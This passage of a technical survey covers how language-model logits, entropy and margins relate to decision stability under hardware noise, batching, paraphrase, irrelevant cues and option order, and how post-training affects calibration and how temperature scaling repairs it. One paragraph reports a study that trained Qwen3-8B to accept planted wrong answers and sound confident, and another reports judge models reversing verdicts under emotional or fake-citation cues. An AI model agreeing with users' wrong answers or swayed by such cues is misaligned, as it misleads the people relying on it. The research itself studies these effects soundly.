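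Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, so that the model could predict the second copy by looking back at the first. Its entropy dropped on the second copy. When they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average level during the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to another 70 percent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

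Entropy at a decision position therefore depends both on how the options compare and on how much the network has lowered its confidence in general. Two prompts could contain the same evidence for B over C and still produce different entropies, for example because one repeats a passage. Higher entropy in that case would not mean that the model was less able to distinguish B from C.

A researcher who can see all the logits before and after an intervention can check whether it shrank every margin by the same factor. If it did, and B's lead over C has halved, then B's lead over D should have halved too. If only the lead over C has shrunk, the intervention has specifically affected the choice between B and C.

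The general component of entropy can still help predict mistakes. An entropy neuron that limits the damage from confident errors brings the model's probabilities closer to its real chance of being right. There is no reason to remove this effect when predicting correctness, although it makes a particular choice harder to explain. The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, all several generations old, and the strength of the effect varied between models.

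Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. In Pythia 410M, these neurons move the distribution towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which the model falls back on when it is uncertain. Such a neuron could change the margin between a common word such as "yes" and a rarer one such as "acceptable" for reasons unrelated to the question.

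### Does the overall level of the logits carry evidence?

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and some researchers believe this loses evidence. They think logits are high on familiar material and low on unfamiliar material, even when the probabilities look the same. LogTokU applies this idea to the logits of a single response. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends it to groups of sampled answers with the same meaning.

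They want to catch mistakes that a model repeats every time. If all the sampled answers to a question agree, the entropy over meanings is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. In some datasets, they report, nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong. Their score takes the logit of each token the model wrote, averages it over the answer, and adds up the averages for all answers with the same meaning. With positive logits, an answer gets a better score if its logits are higher or if more of the samples agree with it. The AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers were these:

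| Model and dataset | All questions: entropy over meanings | All questions: Semantic Energy | Unanimous answers: Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, entropy over meanings is zero, so its AUROC across such questions is exactly 0.5. Semantic Energy does better than chance on these questions, but not by much.

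Whether the improvement comes from the level of the logits is another matter. Rearranging the softmax formula splits any logit into two parts:

$$z_i = \log p_i + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first part is the log-probability, and only the second is the level that softmax discards. Even when all the samples agree, their average log-probability can vary between questions, so it might separate right from wrong answers just as well. Ma and colleagues compare their score with entropy over meanings and with a version that scores each response's logits separately, but not with the average log-probability. Their results show that a token-level score can help when all the samples agree, but they don't show that the discarded level contributes anything.

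There is also reason to doubt that the overall level of the logits should reflect what the model knows, because nothing in the standard training objective links the two. Training rewards a model for giving the right next token a high probability, and adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so it doesn't change the reward. Ma and colleagues concede something similar when they write that the objective doesn't depend on the "scale" of the logits. Strictly, it doesn't depend on a constant shift, since multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. They attribute any useful information in the level to side effects of how training initializes and constrains the weights.

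Software can also change the logits' overall level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that TransformerLens, a library for studying models' internal activations, shifts the logits by default so that they average zero. The same model could therefore get different Semantic Energy scores in two programs that produce identical probabilities. The level may still track familiarity within a particular model, but a threshold chosen for one model has no clear meaning for another. Before using the level, it is worth testing whether it improves on the average log-probability for questions with known answers.

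## Testing whether a decision is stable

A logit margin of 2 means that the second-ranked option has to gain 2 logits on the top option before the model's choice changes. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how much a disturbance can move the logits. Hardware rounding errors usually move them by a fraction of a logit, while a change in the prompt's wording can move them by several.

Suppose the software always takes the most probable token, and let $m$ be the logit margin. With two options, a disturbance changes the choice exactly when it shifts the gap by more than $m$ against the leader. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst case is that the leader falls by $\varepsilon$ and a rival rises by $\varepsilon$, so

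$$m > 2\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the choice stays the same}$$

This guarantee is useful only if we know $\varepsilon$. Researchers can measure it for rounding errors, but the effect of rewording has no upper bound. In Gong and colleagues' coding prompts, changing a verb moved the log-odds of a tool call by about 7. When the prompt changes, a large margin can predict stability but not guarantee it, and researchers have to measure how well it predicts.

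### Rounding errors and long answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which many models run. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up millions of terms, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many requests they process together (the batch size).

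Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of these settings, always taking the most probable token. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations in BF16, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points, but the length of the model's answers also varied by thousands of tokens. At one point where two runs diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, a logit margin of 0.125. The second run gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent.

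*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured margins and noise on the same scale. It ran three models on three types of GPU and compared the outputs token by token. In BF16, 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. Changing the GPU shifted the logit margin by a median of only 0.063. The median margin at the first token that differed was 0.125. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size this is the smallest possible nonzero margin.

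These shifts are tiny compared with the median margin over all tokens, which was between 4 and 19 depending on the model. Long answers diverge anyway because they contain many tokens, and a few of those are close to a tie. Below a margin of about 0.1, Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens with a margin under $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. If we take $\rho = 0.1$ and the median shift, the exposed share is

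$$0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.006$$

or about six tokens in a thousand. Half of the shifts favour the leader and do no harm, so the chance of a flip is about 0.003 per token. The chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is then $1 - (1 - 0.00315)^L$:

| Length of answer | Chance that two GPUs write different text |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.3% |
| 100 tokens | 27% |
| 300 tokens | 61% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% |

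After the first flip, the two runs continue from different text. Among the runs that diverged in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, the first flip came after 65 to 208 tokens on average, somewhat earlier than the figures above imply. One possible reason is that the chance of a flip depends on the average shift, which a few large shifts can pull above the median. The researchers' own calculation, which uses the full range of shifts, gave rates that were typically 1.5 times those measured across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and arithmetic. The measured rates ranged from 0.08 to 100 percent.

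The number of tokens generated before the decision therefore matters as much as the margin. Noise of this size won't change a one-letter answer with a margin of 4, but the same margin after 1,000 tokens of reasoning is little evidence of whether another GPU would have produced the same reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a safe level of noise. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, tracked how often rounding changed Qwen3-14B's answers to medical questions. These flips were rare while the accumulated error was small and much more common above a threshold, so they argue that keeping the error below that threshold is enough. Cooper and colleagues find no such threshold; by their formula, reducing the noise tenfold reduces flips tenfold but never eliminates them. Both findings could be right, because once flips are rare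 enough, a test set of ordinary size won't contain any. The difference hardly matters for a single medical answer, but it does matter for a service that generates millions of tokens a day.

Batch size alone can also cause flips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's choices at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The batch changed 62 choices, all of them among the 1,405 positions with a margin below 0.05. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the changes. In a related test, batching changed more than half of the margins when the texts were 256 tokens long but had no effect when they were 512 tokens long. A published flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and text length.

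Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens in the five models they tested. Their system recomputes a token with slower, repeatable arithmetic only when its margin is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, recomputing 18.6 percent of the tokens made every output in their tests reproducible. A DeepSeek reasoning model, which had more near-ties, needed 49.5 percent of its tokens recomputed.

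### Rewording the prompt

Studies of rewording mostly report accuracy, which can understate how many answers change. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If 12 percent of answers become wrong and 4 percent become right, accuracy falls by 8 points although 16 percent of answers changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore reports the two directions separately.

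Results that suggest stability need the same caution. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether to protect a living being or an object first, and reworded 262 of the prompts. The share of choices that put the living being first did not change reliably in any of four models, but individual choices could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested older models that classified statements about cause and effect, and found that paraphrasing left accuracy about the same but changed the entropy over the options. Most of those models were guessing, so their accuracy would have changed little even if their answers had changed.

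The margin can also change less than the probabilities it is computed from. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options and kept each option's most probable wording. In one test, the average log-probability rose by 1.50 for right answers and 1.79 for wrong ones, making them roughly 4.5 and 6 times as probable, respectively. The average gap between right and wrong answers changed by only 0.29 in log-probability, though the gap on individual questions may have changed much more.

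### Close verdicts and irrelevant cues

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how the margin relates to flips in eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model judged which of two responses to a question was better, on 972 items with the better response labeled in advance.

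The researchers then altered the prompts by adding a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a fake citation, an emotional tone, or a claim that 90 percent of people prefer one response. They sent each altered prompt once and each original prompt twice. Repeating the original shows how often a model changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same, so the effect of a cue is the share of changed verdicts beyond that baseline.

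Lukassen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 100,668 verdicts on altered prompts, relating whether each verdict flipped to the original margin, the cue, the judge and the item. They define the margin as the distance of the probability from 0.5, which is half the probability margin used elsewhere in this field. Each extra 0.1 of margin multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47. For example, if verdicts given with a probability of 0.6 flip 20 percent of the time, similar verdicts at 0.7 should flip about 10.5 percent of the time.

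The cue mattered too. These are the odds of a flip relative to a neutral note saying that one of the assistants is a software engineer:

| Cue | Odds of a flip |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 18.3 |
| Fake citation on the better response | 6.7 |
| Claimed majority for the worse response | 4.7 |
| Responses in the opposite order | 4.7 |
| Fake citation on the worse response | 3.1 |
| Note about an assistant's favourite food | 1.0 |

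An emotional tone offsets almost 0.4 of margin, since $\log 18.3 / {-\log 0.47} \approx 3.9$. By this estimate, a verdict given with a probability of 0.95 is as likely to flip under an emotional rewrite as one given with 0.56 or 0.57 under the neutral note. The comparison is rough because the two cues were tested on different sets of questions. But the effect is also large in the raw counts, where rewriting the better response in an emotional tone reversed about half of the verdicts that the models had given with a probability above 0.9.

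Part of the link between margin and flips is arithmetic. With two options, a verdict flips exactly when its probability crosses 0.5, so a verdict with a larger margin needs a larger shift to flip. If a cue moved all verdicts by similar amounts, close ones would flip more often. The experiment adds a measurement of the shifts, which for most cues were too small to reverse a confident verdict.

The design also explains why the odds of flipping were 1.54 times as high for correct verdicts as for incorrect ones. Most of the cues either promoted the worse response or counted against the better one, so they could mainly turn correct verdicts into incorrect ones. The higher odds therefore don't show that correct verdicts are inherently less stable.

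Counting flips misses some of the effect. With four of the cues, the typical model gave the same verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 percent of prompts. These shifts matter if someone uses the probability itself as a score.

### Preferring a letter to an answer

In multiple-choice questions, a large margin for "A" may reflect a preference for the letter and not for the answer beside it. Suppose a model must approve or refuse a request. It slightly favours approval, by 0.5 logits, but it also favours the letter A over B by 2 logits. If the two preferences add up, swapping the options gives:

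| Options | Margin of A over B | Choice | Probability | Margin of "approve" over "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A approve, B refuse | 2.5 | A, approve | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| A refuse, B approve | 1.5 | A, refuse | 0.82 | −1.5 |

The model looks confident both times, but its decision has reversed. The average of the last column, $(2.5 - 1.5)/2 = 0.5$, is the preference for approval. Half the difference between the two values, $(2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2$, is the preference for the letter A. Without the preference for A, the probability of "approve" would be 0.62.

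For $K$ options, the researcher can rotate the list so that each answer appears once beside each letter. If $a_c$ is the model's preference for answer $c$ and $b_\ell$ its preference for letter $\ell$, the log-probability of $c$ in rotation $s$ is

$$\log p_s(c) = a_c + b_{\ell(c,s)} - \log Z_s$$

where $Z_s$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Over all $K$ rotations, every answer collects every letter's bonus once. The bonuses therefore cancel when we subtract one answer's average from another's, leaving $a_c - a_d$. This works fully only if the letter's effect is the same for every answer.

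Some researchers average the probabilities instead. In the example, this gives "approve" $(0.92 + 0.18)/2 = 0.55$. With two options, both methods always pick the same answer, but the probabilities differ, so researchers should report which method they used. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders. This doubled the computation and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, and only the largest gain was clearly different from zero.

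An option's letter and position usually change together, because A is normally listed first. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over which of the two affects a model's answer more. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) removed the letters and found that the order still affected the answers. In a test on legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered most, followed by the letter. Rotating the options averages out both effects, but separating them also requires changing the labels.

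*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 41 models and 12 benchmarks. A common measure of letter bias is the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter. Ok, Park and Lee show that when every answer appears equally often in every position, this measure equals the flip rate multiplied by the spread. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer changes with the order of the options, and the spread is how unevenly its choices on those questions fall across the letters. A model with a flip rate of 40 percent and a spread of 0.05 therefore gets the same score, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 10 percent and a spread of 0.20.

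Ok and colleagues found that the margin between the two leading options in a single order was a good predictor of which answers would change in other orders, with a median AUROC of 0.85. They also combined each order with its reverse by multiplying the probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging the logit margins. This removed about a third of the flips, but partly because the models settled on the same wrong answer in every order, so a stable answer isn't necessarily correct.

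A model can also be sensitive to order without preferring any position. *Maya a1* (2026) gave models 270 questions, each with 12 options shown in 24 random orders. The most stable model still changed its answer on 10.7 percent of the questions, although the position of the right answer had no detectable effect on its accuracy. Correcting for letter preference would do little to make such a model's answers more stable.

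### A test procedure

The researcher first records the exact prompt and settings. Cooper and colleagues found that the Llama 3.2 prompt template inserts the current date. When their runs spanned two days, the date change alone caused up to 37.6 percent of the outputs to differ, which looked like hardware noise. The researcher also needs to confirm that the measured token expresses the decision, since the first token can indicate a different answer from the one the model writes.

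The next step is to vary one thing at a time:

| Disturbance | Repeats for each question |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt and settings) | At least 2 |
| Hardware and batch size | Once in each setting the system will use |
| Option order | Both orders for two options, every rotation for a short list, 24 or more random orders for a long one |
| Wording | About 5 paraphrases across many questions, or 60 for one important decision |
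| Irrelevant cue | Once on each option, plus a neutral note as a control |

The figure is 60 because a short run of unchanged answers proves little. If none of ten independent rewordings flips the answer, the flip rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 30 rewordings the upper limit is 9.5 percent, and with 60 it is about 5 percent ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$). The rewordings must resemble what real users would write, and someone has to check that they preserve the meaning. For a set of questions, adding questions usually helps more than adding rewordings, because rewordings of one question tend to produce similar results.

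For long option lists, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) estimates the results from a sample of the possible orders. It also reports worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order. A sample can overstate this share but not understate it, since an untested order might still produce a mistake.

Along with the margin and its scale, a report should give the flip rate for each disturbance and for plain repetition. Subtracting the repetition rate from the disturbance rate slightly understates the effect of the disturbance. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, a cue changes 20 percent of verdicts and chance changes 10 percent. Of 100 verdicts, chance reverses 2 of the 20 that the cue changed and alters 8 of the other 80. This leaves 26 percent different from the original, so the subtraction gives 16 percent instead of the cue's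 actual 20. If the right answers are known, the report should also separate changes from right to wrong from changes from wrong to right.

The most useful addition is the distribution of shifts in the logit margin, including shifts that did not change the decision. A researcher can use it to estimate the chance that a new decision will flip, given its margin. Suppose that, of 200 rewordings of similar two-option questions, 30 reduced the margin by more than 1 logit and 4 reduced it by more than 3. A new decision with a margin of 1 logit then has an estimated 15 percent chance of changing under a rewording, and one with a margin of 3 has a 2 percent chance. The estimate assumes that shifts are about as large for confident decisions as for close ones, which the researcher can check by comparing the two groups. If the shifts differ, the estimate should use only past decisions with a similar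 margin.

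## Calibrating confidence and setting a threshold

A stable decision can still be wrong, so before acting on one, a user needs to know how often answers given with that much confidence are right. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, the output probabilities are often a fair guide to this. Post-training usually makes them less reliable, but recalibrating them on a modest number of labelled cases can restore much of the lost reliability.

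### Why learning to predict text calibrates a model

During pretraining, the model's loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.70 on many two-option questions, but is right on only 60 percent of them. Its average loss on these questions is

$$-0.6\log 0.70 - 0.4\log 0.30 = 0.696$$

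Lowering the 0.70 to 0.60 would cut the loss to 0.673. For any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average loss $L$ has the slope

$$\frac{dL}{dc} = \frac{c-a}{c(1-c)}$$

which is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. A miscalibrated model could therefore reduce its loss without learning anything new about the questions.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to answers of any length. They group a model's possible replies by meaning and define confidence as the total probability of the largest group. Now multiply the probability of every reply in that group by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale, where $\tau$ may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else. Among questions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average loss changes by

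$$\Delta L = \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

Because the curve is convex and its slope at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, some adjustment lowers the loss unless $c = a$. In the example, $\tau = -0.44$ turns 0.70 into 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss, a property they call local loss optimality.

The theorem doesn't show that real models have this property, so Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Because a model writes one token at a time, making an answer less likely in all its wordings means adjusting the probabilities of the first token. To do that, the model has to estimate how likely it is to end up giving that answer. The condition for calibration is therefore that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers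 before it starts writing, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. A one-letter answer meets this condition automatically, because the first token's distribution is the distribution over answers. Written reasoning often doesn't meet it, because the model can't predict where a long calculation will lead. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker versions of the steps beyond the theorem, so the explanation rests partly on their experiments.

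They ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The results therefore apply to confidence computed from sampled answers, not to the probability of a single token.

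Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of these were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated, as the theory predicts.

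The theory also suggests why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new data starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving, and end up with a model whose loss a simple adjustment could reduce. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss starts to rise.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that training on human preferences damaged calibration.

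### How rewards sharpen the distribution

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This gives the model a different incentive from text prediction. Take a type of question on which B is right 60 percent of the time and C the other 40 percent, with nothing in the question to tell the cases apart. If the model answers B with probability $p$ and earns 1 for a right answer, its expected reward is

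$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

Training on text prediction would settle at $p = 0.6$, where the average reward is 0.52, but the reward is highest at $p = 1$, where it averages 0.60. At $p = 1$ the model's confidence is 1.00 but its accuracy is 0.60, and it still hasn't learned which questions are the exceptions.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so an optimal policy puts no probability on wrong ones. The reward therefore provides no incentive to spread probability across different answers when the model is uncertain which is right. Their conclusion that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response is too strong, because spreading it over several correct responses gives the same expected reward.

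Sharpening on one prompt can also spread to others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, points out that a model's internal vectors for different texts tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Because of this overlap, one part of each training update also raises the rewarded token's probability in unrelated contexts. The model usually favoured the rewarded tokens already, so its distribution becomes more concentrated. The other part of the update can have different effects in different contexts, so the analysis explains the tendency but doesn't predict its size.

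### Calibration before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated two possible causes of the damage: the training itself, and the chat format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters on the MMLU knowledge test. These are the calibration errors:

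| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, training raised the error by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format raised them by another 0.027 and 1.1 points. The paper describes an error computed over all four options, but the figures look like errors for the leading option alone. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58 percent of the time, like Gemma 3 4B, would have an error of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 for the leading option alone.

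Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced part of the chat format's effect to who appears to have given the answer. They showed models a question with an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability the models assigned to "true". That probability was on average 0.158 higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error by 0.098 on average, without retraining.

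Instruction tuning often continues ordinary prediction training on example conversations, without using rewards. By Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, this should preserve calibration. In their comparison of three models built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the one trained on examples were better calibrated than the one that had also had preference training. However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training on examples can also harm calibration. The findings are compatible because the theory predicts calibration only on data like the training data, and example conversations differ from multiple-choice tests. The effect may also depend on the task. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened many uncertainty measures on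 multiple-choice questions but may have improved some on questions without a fixed list of options.

For reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the calibration error alone can be deceptive. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and computed its confidence from token probabilities. On one competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

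| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The calibration error fell even though the model became more overconfident and worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. If a model is 98 percent confident in every answer, its calibration error is 0.98 minus its accuracy, so the error shrinks as the model gets better at mathematics. Ma, Wen and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, this figure can't be larger than the calibration error, but the reported figure is larger, so they must have computed it differently, which makes the direction of the change more trustworthy than its size.

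In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) link overconfidence to falling entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. After training, both kinds of response had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. Penalizing high entropy made both effects stronger, and rewarding it made them weaker. Confidence therefore became less informative, but they did not compute a calibration error, so the experiment does not show how far confidence was from accuracy.

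Some rewards make a model underconfident rather than overconfident. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-3B's confidence as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. Standard reinforcement learning raised the calibration error from about 0.10 to 0.21. Training only on successful attempts raised it to 0.19 and made the model overconfident. Training only on failures raised it to 0.24, but made the model underconfident, even when its answers were right. Penalising failed attempts lowers the probability of every token in them, including the sound steps.

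Training a model to agree with users did not clearly worsen its calibration in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), despite the paper's title. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for accepting planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Its calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.38$). The test was weak, since the training was short and the model often corrected the planted errors when Sahoo sampled its replies beforehand.

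### Training that limits the damage

A common safeguard is a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for moving token probabilities away from those of the original model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, calibration error was 0.125 with the penalty and 0.21 without it, but accuracy on mathematics problems was also lower, at 51 percent instead of 61. The penalty grows without limit when the trained model favours a token that was very unlikely under the original, which discourages new ways of reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a mixture of itself and the original. If the trained model's share of the mixture is $\alpha$, the penalty for favouring a token can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. They report that this keeps the accuracy gains and restores the original model's calibration.

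An entropy bonus is another option, and it does not necessarily reduce accuracy. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus during training to hold entropy near its starting level, the model did better on competition problems than one trained without the bonus.

Ma, Wen and colleagues have the model write a numerical confidence after its answer and train the two parts separately. They reward the answer for being right and the confidence for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. The written confidence had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was about the same as the best from ordinary reinforcement learning.

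This calibrates the number the model writes, not the token probabilities behind its answer. Written numbers also tend to be coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a set of film reviews, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95 percent. Weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities gave a finer and more useful score.

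### Repairing the probabilities with labelled cases

Someone who can't retrain the model can still correct its probabilities. The simplest method is temperature scaling. The researcher collects cases with known answers, records the logits of the options, and finds the temperature that gives the right answers the lowest average loss:

$$T^{\ast} = \arg\min_T\ -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

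Here $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of option $k$ in case $i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer. The researcher divides the logits of all new cases by $T^{\ast}$ before computing confidence. This changes neither which option has the highest probability nor the temperature at which the model generates text.

With two options, the confidence depends only on the logit margin:

| Logit margin | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
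|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

If answers with a margin of 2 are right 73 percent of the time, the model is overconfident at $T = 1$, and a temperature of 2 corrects the overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

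One number can correct only one kind of error. In the two-option case, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the condition that determines $T^{\ast}$:

$$\sum_i m_i\,\big(\hat{p}_i - c_i\big) = 0$$

where $m_i$ is the margin, $\hat{p}_i$ the corrected confidence, and $c_i$ is 1 if the leading answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Confidence and accuracy therefore match on average, weighted by margin, but not necessarily at each margin. Suppose half the cases have a margin of 2 and half a margin of 4, and the model is right 73 percent of the time in both groups. The best temperature is about 3.3, which gives confidences of 0.65 and 0.77. Neither is correct, because the larger margin carries no information and temperature scaling can't remove the difference.

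More flexible methods can correct more kinds of error but require estimating more numbers. Platt scaling adds a constant to the rescaled margin, which can correct a general tilt towards "yes". Matrix scaling replaces each option's log-probability with a weighted combination of all of them plus a constant, which takes 20 numbers for four options. Sahoo fitted these numbers on 200 labelled questions and tested them on 800 others, and the calibration error fell by 40 to 64 percent in the three versions of the model. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 points, because matrix scaling can change which option has the highest probability. After scaling, the calibration error was 0.042 for the model trained to be sycophantic, 0.037 for the one trained on ordinary questions and 0.060 for the one with no extra training. Because the model with no extra training had the largest error, these results don't support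 Sahoo's argument, based on the first two figures, that sycophancy training left some error that scaling couldn't remove.

Rescaling can't recover information that the confidence score has lost. Ma, Wen and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, training a small network to predict correctness from the reinforcement-trained model's token probabilities. On one competition, the calibration error improved only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.363, and the AUROC worsened from 0.736 to 0.642.

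The corrected probabilities need testing on labelled cases that were not used for fitting. A model that always reports its average accuracy has no calibration error, so the test should include a score that also rewards higher confidence on answers that are more likely to be right. One choice is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 0.7, its Brier score is 0.21. If it instead reports 0.9 on half the cases and 0.5 on the other half, and is right at those rates, its score is 0.17.

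### From costs to a threshold

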